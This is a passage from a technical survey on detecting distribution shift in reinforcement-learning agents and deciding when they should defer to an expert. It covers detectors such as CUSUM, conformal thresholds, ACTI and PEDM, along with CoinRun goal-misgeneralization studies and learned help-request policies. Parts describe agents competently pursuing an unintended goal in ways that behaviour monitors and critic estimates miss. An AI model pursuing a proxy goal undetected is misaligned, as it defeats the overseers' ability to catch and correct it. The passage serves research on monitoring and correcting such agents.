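Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā).

Suppose Ā is 0.40 and a fault raises every score to 0.45. No single score stands out, but the total grows by 0.05 per step and reaches a threshold of 1 after 20 steps. Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold aiming for alarms in 1% of familiar episodes. In their published algorithm, however, the total can fall below zero during calibration but not in deployment. The total therefore tends to be higher in deployment, and the false-alarm rate could exceed 1%.

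### A conformal threshold for transitions

None of these scores comes with a guaranteed detection rate. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) tries to provide one through conformal calibration. Its detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs it, usually with larger errors on inputs unlike its training data. The conditional version compresses and reconstructs the next state given the current state, which it should do well only if that next state often followed the current one in training.

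The method sets its threshold and raises alarms as follows:

1. Run the agent in the training environment for M steps and record the reconstruction error of each network, which gives 5M errors.
2. Choose δ, sort the errors from lowest to highest and take the one in position δ × 5M as the threshold.
3. In deployment, raise the alarm if none of the five errors for a transition is below the threshold.

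With δ at 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile of errors on familiar transitions, so a network's error on a new familiar transition will be above it about 95% of the time. Prashant and colleagues say that setting the threshold this way guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ, which would mean that the detector catches at least 95% of out-of-distribution transitions. The calibration data don't support that guarantee because they contain only familiar transitions.

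Extending this to unfamiliar transitions requires assuming that their errors tend to be at least as large as those on familiar transitions. The assumption fails if the networks reconstruct the unfamiliar states well. *DEEDEE* (2025), which proposes a detector that needs less compute, also warns that the method is sensitive to reconstruction quality. Even if the assumption holds, a transition is detected only when all five errors exceed the threshold. Each network's error might fall below it on a different 5% of transitions, so the guaranteed detection rate would be 75%, not 95%.

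By the same arithmetic, the detector would flag 75% to 95% of familiar transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use several networks to reduce false positives. But an alarm that went off at random 95% of the time would also catch 95% of unfamiliar transitions. With the 95th percentile as the threshold instead, the calibration would limit false alarms to about 5% of familiar transitions but would not guarantee any detection rate.

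The detectors' inputs largely determine which shifts they can pick up:

| Detector | What it examines | Changes it can detect | Changes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, Deep SVDD | Current state | Readings or images unlike those in training | Delays, and new dynamics that have not yet led to unusual states |
| Ensemble disagreement | State and action | Situations with little training data | A new outcome in a familiar situation |
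| PEDM | State, action and next state | Large changes in dynamics | Small errors that persist |
| DEXTER | Last ten states | Changes in how a reading varies over time | Brief events and changed relations between readings |
| Conditional autoencoder | Current and next state | Unfamiliar states and transitions | Changes that the networks can still reconstruct |

### Measuring how well a detector ranks

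Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalous steps a detector flags against the share of normal steps it flags, at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. If two anomalous steps score 5 and 3 and two normal steps score 4 and 2, the anomalous step scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has 0.5.

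Nasvytis and colleagues tested DEXTER on three simulated control tasks by adding noise that stayed the same size but changed partway through each episode from independent to correlated over time. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 28 of 30 settings. PEDM's AUROC averaged 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected the state itself. PEDM did better than DEXTER when the dynamics changed severely. When a strong outside force acted on a cart balancing a pole, PEDM scored 1.0 and DEXTER 0.56. With a weaker force, PEDM scored 0.59 and DEXTER 0.72. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

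Prashant and colleagues changed properties of the environment, such as gravity, or perturbed the agent's actions. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, their detector identified these changes with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.65 for PEDM and 0.66 for DEXTER. AUROC covers all thresholds, so this result does not test the guarantee, which concerns one threshold.

### Comparing scores at the same time step

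AUROC can be misleading if scores drift during an episode. Suppose a detector's score is always 1 early in a landing and 3 near the ground, with or without a fault. If researchers introduce a fault partway down and compare the scores before and after it, the detector will appear to find every fault.

*OOD-RL-Bench* corrects for this with matched-time comparison. For every episode with a fault, it runs a clean episode from the same random seed. After the fault begins, it compares the score at each step with the clean episode's score at the same step. In the example, both scores would be 3, and the AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.5.

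The benchmark tested eight detectors on LunarLander with a single trained policy. The detectors learned from 30 familiar episodes, then scored 20 episodes for each of nine anomalies. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and the anomaly always began a third of the way through. The table gives the best detector for each anomaly by matched-time AUROC:

| Anomaly | What it does | How it is applied | Best detector | AUROC |
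|---|---|---|---|---|
| State noise | Adds random errors to every reading | To stored data | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Dropout | Sets random readings to zero | To stored data | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Correlation break | Shuffles some readings across time | To stored data | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Regime switch | Shifts all readings and spreads them out | To stored data | KDE | 0.997 |
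| Observation delay | Replaces states with earlier ones | To stored data | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Stuck actuator | Repeats an earlier action | During the run | KDE | 0.919 |
| Dynamics scaling | Enlarges every change of state | During the run | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Gradual drift | Enlarges changes by a growing factor | During the run | PEDM | 0.869 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Scales changes only when the main engine fires | During the run | PEDM | 0.636 |

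Of the eight detectors, PEDM had the best average, at 0.874. The time-series detector, a simpler relative of DEXTER, came second at 0.839, and Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.649. DEXTER itself was not among the eight.

Matched-time comparison most affected a detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart. Its average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539. On clean episodes, its scores separated the first third of the episode from the rest with an AUROC of 0.812, so most of its apparent success came from tracking elapsed time.

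A good ranking also doesn't ensure an early alarm. In the benchmark, PEDM's alarm threshold was the highest score among held-out familiar transitions. For dynamics scaling, PEDM took an average of 297 of the remaining 334 steps to raise the alarm, counting episodes with no alarm as the full 334. The time-series detector had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.899, but raised the alarm after 27 steps.

### A calibrated and smoothed score

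Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew followed their *OOD-RL-Bench* with a larger test. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared fifteen detectors in six environments, including three simulated walking or running robots and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten policies for each environment so that the results would not depend on one agent's behavior.

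Their own detector, ACTI, addresses a weakness of prediction error, which can be high simply because a transition is hard to predict. ACTI therefore trains a second model that works backwards, from the next state to the current one. If both models find a transition equally hard, the difference between their log-likelihoods should cancel out the difficulty:

iₜ = log q_f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log q_r(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ).

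Here q_f and q_r are the probability densities that the forward and backward models assign to the observed transition. ACTI then calibrates this contrast against clean episodes at the same time step and averages the result over the last 20 steps:

zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / max(σ(t), 10⁻⁶)

Sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₉) / 20

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the contrast at step t in clean episodes. The small constant prevents division by zero, and the average covers fewer steps at the start of an episode. Suppose the clean contrast at step 300 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A contrast of 3.5 then gives z = 3. If the previous 19 values of z were all 0.8, the smoothed score is 0.91, but it reaches 3 if z stays at 3 for 20 steps.

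ACTI had the highest average matched-time AUROC, at 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. Its lead was widest for the mildest anomalies, where its AUROC was 0.923 and PEDM's was 0.827. ACTI took 1.7 microseconds to score a transition, compared with 222 for PEDM. DEXTER typically took about 18 milliseconds, which would be too slow for a robot that makes 100 decisions a second.

The backward model does not explain this success. Mittag and colleagues also tested a forward-only version with the same calibration and smoothing. ACTI's AUROC was 0.002 lower than this version's, a difference that was not significant, and ACTI raised the alarm about two steps later. They recommend the simpler, forward-only version.

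Smoothing mattered much more. At medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of one raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but delayed the alarm by four steps. This gain of 0.040 is about as large as ACTI's overall lead over PEDM, which scores each transition separately, so smoothing PEDM's scores might close much of the gap.

The study also confirmed that drift is easily mistaken for detection. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later steps of clean episodes as anomalous, eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, appeared to detect the non-existent anomaly. In an early trial with one policy and no matched-time comparison, giving the models the agent's actions seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09, but the gain in the full study was 0.01.

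### What the benchmarks measure

Mittag and colleagues chose the severity of each anomaly without looking at the detectors' results, so they could not favour one method. They measured severity by how much the data changed, for example by the difference between states in the faulty and clean episodes. Only four anomalies met their requirements in all six environments: state noise, dropout, regime switch and stuck actuator. The averages of 0.958 and 0.917 cover only these four.

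A bright new floor could change every pixel in a robot's camera image without affecting its deliveries, while a slightly weaker brake could cause a crash. A severity scale based on how much the data changes would still rate the new floor as worse.

A further limitation is that *OOD-RL-Bench* creates five of its nine anomalies by altering the stored observations after recording a clean episode. The agent has already acted and collected its rewards by then, so these anomalies cannot have affected either, although Mittag and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. An expert who took over would have had no damage to prevent. Three of the four anomalies behind ACTI's average are of this kind, so most of that result concerns finding altered records.

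A real sensor fault would feed the altered readings to the policy, which might act as before or steer into a wall. The benchmark can't distinguish these outcomes. The four anomalies applied during the run can affect the return, but their severity isn't based on how much return the agent loses. The detectors in the ACTI study do not use rewards, and the scores stayed exactly the same when Mittag and colleagues changed only the rewards.

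Nasvytis and colleagues come closer to measuring what matters for deferral, because they chose noise levels that reduced the agent's reward by about 1%, 25% and 50%. However, those reductions came from the independent noise already present in training. The anomaly was the change to correlated noise, and they did not choose the noise levels based on how that change affected reward.

### The burden of false alarms

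In the ACTI study, nearly every detector used the 95th percentile of its clean scores as the threshold, so it raised an alarm on about 5% of clean steps. If each alarm triggers a request for help, the agent would make about 50 needless requests over 1,000 familiar steps. In the earlier delivery example, where a delivery earned 10 and each call for help subtracted 0.5, these requests would subtract 25 from the total reward.

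Smoothed scores tend to stay high for several steps, so the alarms may come in clusters. An expert who kept control through each cluster would be called less often. But a threshold at the 95th percentile may still be too high to catch most anomalies. With thresholds low enough to catch 95% of anomalous steps, ACTI flagged 12.8% of clean steps on average and PEDM 22%.

Most alarms will be false if anomalies are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 steps are anomalous. With ACTI's average rates, the detector would flag 95 of them along with about 1,270 normal steps, so only 7% of its alarms would be genuine.

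Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold or waiting for more evidence, but the agent then acts alone for longer after a fault begins. In the ACTI study, DEXTER took an average of 46 steps to raise the alarm. DEXTER+C, which accumulates its scores, had a slightly lower false-alarm rate but took 132 steps.

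## Telling novelty that affects reward from novelty that does not

A detector can be right that a step is unfamiliar and still waste an expert's time, because the agent may handle the unfamiliar step perfectly well. What matters for deferral is the deferral gain, the return that the expert would add by acting in the novice's place. Novelty and deferral gain can vary separately, which gives four cases:

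| State | Expert would add less than help costs | Expert would add more than help costs |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | An ordinary stretch of pavement | A common type of crossing where the delivery robot often fails |
| Novel | A newly painted wall | A street closed off with tape |

A perfect novelty detector would make the right choice on the ordinary pavement and at the tape, but it would call an operator unnecessarily for the painted wall and fail to call one at the crossing.

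Even well-trained agents encounter familiar states with a high deferral gain. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. The agent failed in about 1 of every 200 ordinary levels. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a circular saw. The agent chooses each action from a single image, so it had no record of the saw, drifted too far to the right in mid-air, and hit it. A player who remembered the saw could have avoided it. The level came from the same generator as the training levels, so a novelty detector would have had little to detect.

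Novelty is reward-relevant if it lowers the return the novice would get by acting alone. Even then, the deferral gain may not be high, because the expert may do no better, as with the remote operator who steered a robot through a bus shelter.

### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is also the standard example of novelty that makes an agent lose reward without disrupting its behaviour. In the original rules, set out in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), the character starts at the far left of each level, and the only reward comes from a single coin at the far right. A level ends when the character hits an obstacle or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

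In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this game and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a capability failure, where the agent dies or gets stuck.

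Such an agent still collects many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins, where it got the coin in 59.13%. A simple program that only ran or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, and the difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

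A monitor that looks for clumsy or aimless behaviour would miss an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that an observed path came from an agent pursuing some goal rather than a policy without one. The probability was 0.9999 both for an agent that went to the right place and for one that went competently to the wrong place, and 0.07 for an agent that got lost.

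The critic's predictions of future reward give no warning either. Langosco and colleagues compared these predictions for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A system that used this critic to estimate the novice's return when acting alone would therefore give much the same estimate whether or not the novice was about to miss the coin.

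### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh and colleagues tested whether an agent with this problem could ask for help in time. They trained the novice on the ordinary game with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common method that trains a policy and a critic together. The expert was another PPO agent, trained on the shifted game with moved coins. The novice then played the shifted game and could ask the expert for one action at a time. Each experiment covered 1,000 randomly generated levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise.

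Five of the triggers used scores from the policy: the maximum probability, the maximum logit, the entropy, and the probability and logit of the action the novice had just sampled.

All five improved on the novice alone, even when it rarely asked for help, and Trinh and colleagues found no significant difference between them. But the novice asked mostly at the right-hand wall, where the coin had always been in training, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level, so most requests came after it had already made its mistake.

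Whichever percentile of the training scores set the threshold, the novice asked for help on almost the same share of steps as designers would have expected in familiar conditions. The problem didn't show in the request rate because the shift had ruined the novice's results without making its policy look less confident overall.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, the anomaly detector that measures distance from a fixed centre. They ran one version on the raw game image and another on the novice's latent features, which are the outputs of its network's next-to-last layer. Both did better than the five action-based triggers, though the raw-image version did only slightly better. The coin takes up few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters, which may explain why its position hardly affected the raw-image score.

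Neither kind of trigger beat asking at random. A novice that asked with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of what it observed, did significantly better than one using the action-based triggers at the same overall rate of requests, and about as well as one using Deep SVDD.

Random requests work here because they are spread across the level. Suppose the novice needs 20 steps to approach and pass the coin, and asks for help with probability 0.1 at each step. The chance of at least one request in that time is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A trigger that makes the same number of requests, but only at the wall, makes none before the mistake. Help at the wall may also achieve little, since the expert supplies only one action before the novice goes back to pushing right. Near a ledge, a single well-timed action can decide whether the character jumps over the coin or lands on it.

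The detector with latent features also spread its requests through the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of the coin. It may therefore have succeeded more because its requests happened to be well timed than because it detected what had changed. Comparing it only with the novice acting alone would have hidden this, so tests of deferral rules need a control that makes requests at random at the same rate.

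To find out how much better a trigger could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two coordination policies directly on the shifted game. Designers could not normally do this, because it requires rewards from the conditions that the agent has yet to meet. One policy saw the game image and the other saw only the novice's latent features. The table shows how often each asked for help:

| Input to the coordination policy | Coin present | Coin absent |
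|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Novice's latent features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both policies did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone. The policy that saw the image asked for help only when the coin was there. The policy that saw the novice's features tended to ask near ledges, where it could be important to know whether to jump and how far. This worked well without tracking the coin because the coin often lay on a ledge in that policy's training levels.

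### Whether the novice's features include the coin

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the novice's features don't capture the coin's existence. If so, no unsupervised trigger that relies on those features could respond to the coin, whatever threshold it used.

The evidence for this is indirect. If a coordination policy can do well by detecting ledges, training does little to make it use the coin, even if the features record it. The difference between 6.1% and 13.4% is also inconclusive, because it could reflect where the ledges are or some trace of the coin. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to predict from the features whether the coin is in view, but Trinh and colleagues don't report one.

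In a similar PPO agent, Hilton and colleagues did find a feature that detects coins. The network once falsely detected a coin when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, and the critic's estimate of the chance of finishing the level jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. This agent had trained for about 2 billion steps on a slightly different version of the game, and the feature was in the third of five convolutional (image-processing) layers. Trinh and colleagues used features from much later in the network, where the coin information may have weakened or merged with signs of the level's end. The coin feature may also depend on a nearby wall, because the coin was always at the end of the level in training.

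Other results from the same agent show how hard it is to prove that a network lacks a piece of information. Hilton and colleagues edited the network to disable its apparent saw detector, which raised the share of levels lost to saws from 0.37% to 12.76%. Making the saws invisible to the unedited network raised it to 32.20%, so the edited network must still have had other ways of detecting saws.

Work on a related agent suggests a third possibility, in which a feature carries information about the goal but its meaning changes with the shift. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a student project, examined a simulated mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. One part of the network was highly active when the path to the cheese led up. When this part was highly active in test mazes where the mouse had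 to choose between two paths, the path to the cheese led up 99.5% of the time if the cheese was near the corner, but only about 39% of the time if it was elsewhere. The mouse still went up 95% of the time when the cheese was elsewhere. Disabling this part raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52% in mazes with the cheese at the bottom right. A detector that monitored only this activity would have measured a value quite normal for training.

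Trinh and colleagues therefore showed that the scores they tried don't respond usefully to the moved coin. We still don't know whether the features encode the coin in some other form.

### Why training data can't settle the question

Better features alone would not enable a system to learn that a moved coin matters. Suppose one reward function, R, gives 10 points for the coin and another, R′, gives 10 points for reaching the end of the level. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, R and R′ give the same reward at every step. The training record would then be identical whichever the designers intended, so any learning method would produce the same policy and the same deferral rule from it.

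In this example, the coin has been moved, the novice would miss it, the expert would collect it on the way to the end, and getting help reduces the reward by 0.5. Deferring adds a net 9.5 if the designers wanted the coin but loses 0.5 if they wanted the character to reach the end, so the same deferral rule can't be right in both cases.

This is an identifiability problem, meaning the data cannot show which of two explanations is true. Langosco and colleagues compare it to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. They conclude that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable in such environments unless the learning method happens to favour the intended goal.

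Deferring whenever any goal consistent with training would make it worthwhile can lead to far too many deferrals, because some reward function that fits the training data would make each new background or repainted wall matter. With the numbers above, a needless deferral loses 0.5 points and a missed coin loses 9.5, so deferring looks worthwhile in any single case. But if 100 steps of a level contain such details, the agent loses 50 points to protect a coin worth 10. The designers need some further reason to treat the coin as relevant to reward and the paint as irrelevant.

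Learning methods favour some goals over others, but the preferences are hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes, with either one goal or two in succession. They then offered the agents pairs of objects and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

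The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, the scores predicted which object it would pick more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The choices also depended on training history. Features an agent learned to pursue in the first stage of training often stayed attractive after the second, even if the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences considerably.

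Designers who know an agent's whole training history may therefore be able to predict which goal it will pursue in new conditions. Brown and Young propose a method for this that predicts their maze agents' choices well. The method could help find the states where an agent will act incorrectly, but only after the designers have specified the correct behavior in those states.

### Adding levels in which the goals differ

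The simplest way to show an agent which goal is intended is to include some training levels where the two goals require different actions. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to run past it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the resulting agent could cope with coins anywhere, including places where none had appeared in training.

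Telling the two apart isn't always easy. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region of the maze, the mouse kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their maximum expected regret instead of maximising their average return. Regret is how far a policy's return falls short of the best possible return in a given level. Suppose 1 level in 1,000 has a moved coin worth 10 points. Ignoring those coins lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so ordinary training gives the agent little incentive to collect them. But its regret in such a level is still 10, so a method that minimises the maximum expected regret cannot neglect it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can result from approximately maximising the average return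 but not from approximately minimising the maximum regret. In grid-world tests, current regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, but they didn't always find the policy that minimises the maximum regret.

These methods change the novice, so they may remove the need for help. They all require a training environment that can produce levels that separate the goals, and designers can only provide for differences they have thought of.

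### Asking a person which goal is right

An alternative is to list the goals that fit the training data and ask about them when they conflict. Armstrong and colleagues tested a version of this idea with an algorithm called ACE. Their figures are the company Aligned AI's own claims about its proprietary method.

ACE first collected images from 50 levels of the shifted game without receiving any rewards. It compared them with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the end and getting the coin. A "prudent" agent then tried to maximise the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the right one, and the agent trained on that candidate for 100,000 steps. The results on 50,000 levels were:

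| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

A single answer improved on the prudent agent's result by about six percentage points, and the person didn't have to supervise any of the play. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and it needed images from the new conditions before it could start.

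Designers could use the candidates to decide when to hand over control, though Armstrong and colleagues did not. The novice can expect about 10 points under either candidate in an ordinary level, or in one where only the background has changed. If the novice is about to run past the coin, it can expect 10 points under one candidate and 0 under the other, so the system would ask for help. This rule could tell harmless novelty from harmful novelty if the list of candidates included the intended goal and few far-fetched ones. Producing that list is the hard part, and outsiders cannot check how a proprietary algorithm does it.

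### Richer features and labels of failure

Trinh and colleagues suggest improving the agent's internal representation so that it captures more than is immediately relevant to reward in training. This might be necessary for the agent to request help early, since it can't react to a coin that it doesn't register. But their experiments show that it isn't sufficient. Deep SVDD made little use of the coin even when it received the raw image, which contained it. The coordination policy that received the same image learned to ask at the right moments because it also received rewards from the shifted game. A more detailed representation could even increase needless requests, because the detector could respond to more harmless changes.

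Failure labels provide information about reward that features lack. Designers could record which deployment episodes went badly and train a model to predict failure from what the agent observed beforehand. The labels have to come from the new conditions. In the ordinary game, the agent reached the end of every level in which it got the coin, so even a complete record of its failures couldn't distinguish the two goals.

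Predicting whether the novice will fail also leaves open how well the expert would do. Outcome labels for both would allow a direct comparison, but collecting them would require letting each act in similar situations and accepting the failures that follow.

### Watching for a rise in cost

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) use measured failures to decide whether a shift has occurred. They count new conditions as out-of-distribution only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than in training. For a robot arm, the cost could be 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one. If a drone flies equally well in any light, a change of lighting doesn't count as a shift.

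The method starts from an upper bound on the policy's expected cost in training conditions. Farid and colleagues train a probability distribution over the weights of a neural network, then draw one set of weights and keep it as the policy. If C is the policy's average cost in m training environments, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true expected cost is at most

C + √R, where R = [D + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / 2m.

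D measures how far training moved the distribution over weights from its starting point. Suppose a CoinRun agent trained this way on 10,000 levels failed in 5% of them, and D is 20. With δ at 0.01, √R is about 0.045, so the bound is about 9.5%. D could be much higher for a large network, which would make the bound looser.

In deployment, the system compares the costs of completed episodes with the bound. If the true failure rate were 9.5%, the agent would miss the coin in four or more of its first ten levels only about 1% of the time, so the system could declare a shift after four misses. Farid and colleagues also run the opposite test, which can confirm that conditions are no worse than in training. If neither test is conclusive, the detector returns "unknown". They report that the method can detect relevant shifts within a handful of trials, both for a drone facing wind or denser obstacles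 and for a robot arm grasping unfamiliar objects.

This avoids the identifiability problem because the cost measurement shows which outcomes count as failures in the new conditions. A depth sensor can measure how close a drone came to an obstacle, but in CoinRun somebody would have to tell the system that reaching the end of a level without the coin was a failure.

The method can't prevent the first failures because it needs them as evidence. It also tests the new conditions as a whole, so it doesn't identify the states where the agent needs help. Suppose only 1 level in 20 has a moved coin and the agent fails in 40% of those levels. Its overall failure rate rises from 5% to about 7%, which is still below the bound of 9.5%. An alarm would not be justified, although an expert could prevent many of the failures in the levels with a moved coin. The method is better suited to deciding whether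 to withdraw an agent or increase supervision than to choosing who acts at each step.

### Shifts that ruin the return and shifts that barely lower it

Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, shows both kinds of novelty in an experiment with a simulated walking robot. Zhao trained a controller that plans its actions from camera images, then changed physical properties of the robot or its surroundings. A separate network extracted a list of features from each short run of images. The system stored the average features for ordinary walking and for walking with three and five times the usual torso mass. During use, if the current features were closest to the average for ordinary walking, the controller acted alone. Otherwise, a small network trained for the heavier torso added a correction to each action.

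Zhao calls the choice to leave the controller alone a "reject" option, because it rejects the use of an expert. The table shows how often the system made that choice under four changes that the experts had not trained on:

| Change | Average return of the controller alone | Treated as ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Torso mass doubled | 40 | 29.8% |
| Motor gear ratio cut to 0.3 of normal | 63 | 45.7% |
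| Friction changed to 0.2 | 935 | 98.9% |
| Damping doubled | 976 | 99.6% |

Zhao doesn't report the return in the unchanged environment, but in one passage treats a return of about 90 as close to it. That conflicts with the reported returns above 900, and with the finding that one unsuccessful method lowered the return in the unchanged environment by 410 points. The maximum return in this family of tasks is 1,000, so returns above 900 mean the changes to friction and damping can't have done much harm.

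For those two changes, the system almost always left the controller alone, as a good deferral rule should. Unneeded corrections can do harm even when there is no penalty for using them. An earlier version without the reject option, which always applied a correction, lowered the return by 23 points with the changed friction and by 18 with the changed damping, compared with 8 and 3 for the later version.

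The change in gearing is a reason not to rely on this detector. The change ruined the agent's return, but the system treated it as ordinary almost half the time. Its features were about as close to the average for ordinary walking as to the average for a tripled torso mass.

The images show how the robot moves but don't directly show its mass or friction. The detector may therefore have picked up the stumbling that followed a harmful change, which would explain why harmless changes seldom triggered it. If so, it would respond to reward-relevant novelty only after the robot had begun to fail, much like the CoinRun novice at the wall. Zhao's figures don't include the delay before detection, so they can't confirm this.

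Detection was more reliable for heavier torsos. A refined version of the detector achieved an AUROC of at least 0.99 in separating ordinary walking from walking with three to eight times the usual torso mass. But none of eight methods could reliably tell known masses from new ones. The system could therefore detect that the torso was too heavy, but could not reliably determine whether it had a suitable expert.

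Even the right expert added little reward. With three times the torso mass, the controller alone earned about 26 points, and the expert added 5 to 7. With five times the mass, the controller earned about 27, and the expert added 6 to 8. These gains were statistically significant but recovered only a small part of a loss that was probably several hundred points. The novelty clearly affected reward, and the system detected it almost every time, but deferring to the available experts helped little. With a penalty of 10 points per episode for calling them, deferral would have made the result worse.

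## Learning a policy for when to ask

Designers who choose a confidence score or a detector are guessing that it will track the deferral gain. They can instead train a coordination policy on the results of asking for help, if an expert is available during that training. Often the expert and the new conditions both first appear at deployment, so the designers have to prepare the policy without seeing how the expert performs under those conditions.

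### Training with an expert at hand

Singh, Weihs and colleagues (2022), in *Ask4Help*, trained a request policy for a simulated robot that searches homes for an object. The novice is an existing navigation agent whose weights stay fixed. The request policy is a small second network. At each step, it takes as input the novice's memory, a list of numbers that summarises the episode so far, and decides whether the novice or the expert takes the next action. The expert is a planner that has access to the shortest path to the object. The novice was trained in 45 scenes and the request policy in 15 others, and they were tested in scenes new to both.

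The request policy learns through reinforcement learning, using penalties instead of a confidence threshold. Failing the task subtracts 10 from the reward, the first request in an episode subtracts 1, and each step by the expert subtracts 0.01. In one test, the expert took an average of 17 steps per episode, so that much help carries a penalty of 1.17. Asking is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 11.7 percentage points.

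Users differ in how much they mind failure. If the penalty for failure were only 1, asking for 17 steps of help would never be worthwhile, but if it were 30, the request would only need to reduce the chance of failure by 3.9 percentage points. Singh and colleagues therefore varied the penalty between 1 and 30 from one training episode to the next and gave the policy the current value as an input, so users can change the penalty without retraining anything.

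When the expert took 13% of the steps, the success rate rose from 52% to 86%. To succeed more than 90% of the time, the learned policy needed the expert for 17% of steps, while asking at random required 41%. The learned policy also did better at every level of help than a rule that defers when the margin between the two most probable actions is small. Both alternatives used a novice trained on all 60 scenes, which gave them an advantage.

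In a harder task, the robot had to rearrange a room to match a picture:

| Who decides when to ask | Steps taken by the expert | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (novice alone) | 0% | 6.9% |
| Learned policy | 39% | 90.4% |
| Random requests | 40% | 77.5% |
| Margin rule | 48% | 81.4% |
| Random requests | 50% | 83.6% |
| Margin rule | 63% | 89.9% |
| Random requests | 70% | 89.6% |
| Nobody (expert alone) | 100% | 92.8% |

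The margin rule did about as well as asking at random, much as confidence scores had done no better than random requests in CoinRun. The learned policy needed far less help than the margin rule or random requests to reach the same success rate. The timing of its requests also mattered in the search task. Singh and colleagues tested schedules in which the novice acted for a fixed number of steps and the expert then took over for the rest of the episode. The best schedule used 40 expert steps and succeeded 82.3% of the time, while the learned policy used an average of 17 expert steps and succeeded 86.3% of the time.

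The planner is a convenient expert for training, but a deployed robot would ask a person. In a trial with 11 people and 131 episodes, the success rate was 81.6% with human help, 87.7% with the planner and 55.7% with no help. Many of the failures with human help occurred because people ended the search when they could see the object, but the task requires the robot to be within a metre of it. When Singh and colleagues made 80% of the planner's actions random, the success rate was 61.8% and the expert's share of the steps rose from 11% to 20%. The policy had been trained with a reliable expert, so it had not learned to ask less when the advice was poor.

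These results concern a fairly mild shift. The request policy was trained in homes the novice had never seen, so it could learn what the novice's memory looks like when the robot is lost in a new home, and the test homes came from the same simulator. A different change, such as a slippery floor, might not show up in the novice's memory in the same way. The novice also doesn't learn from the help it gets, so it may ask again in the same place, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge would frustrate users.

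### Asking for a reset

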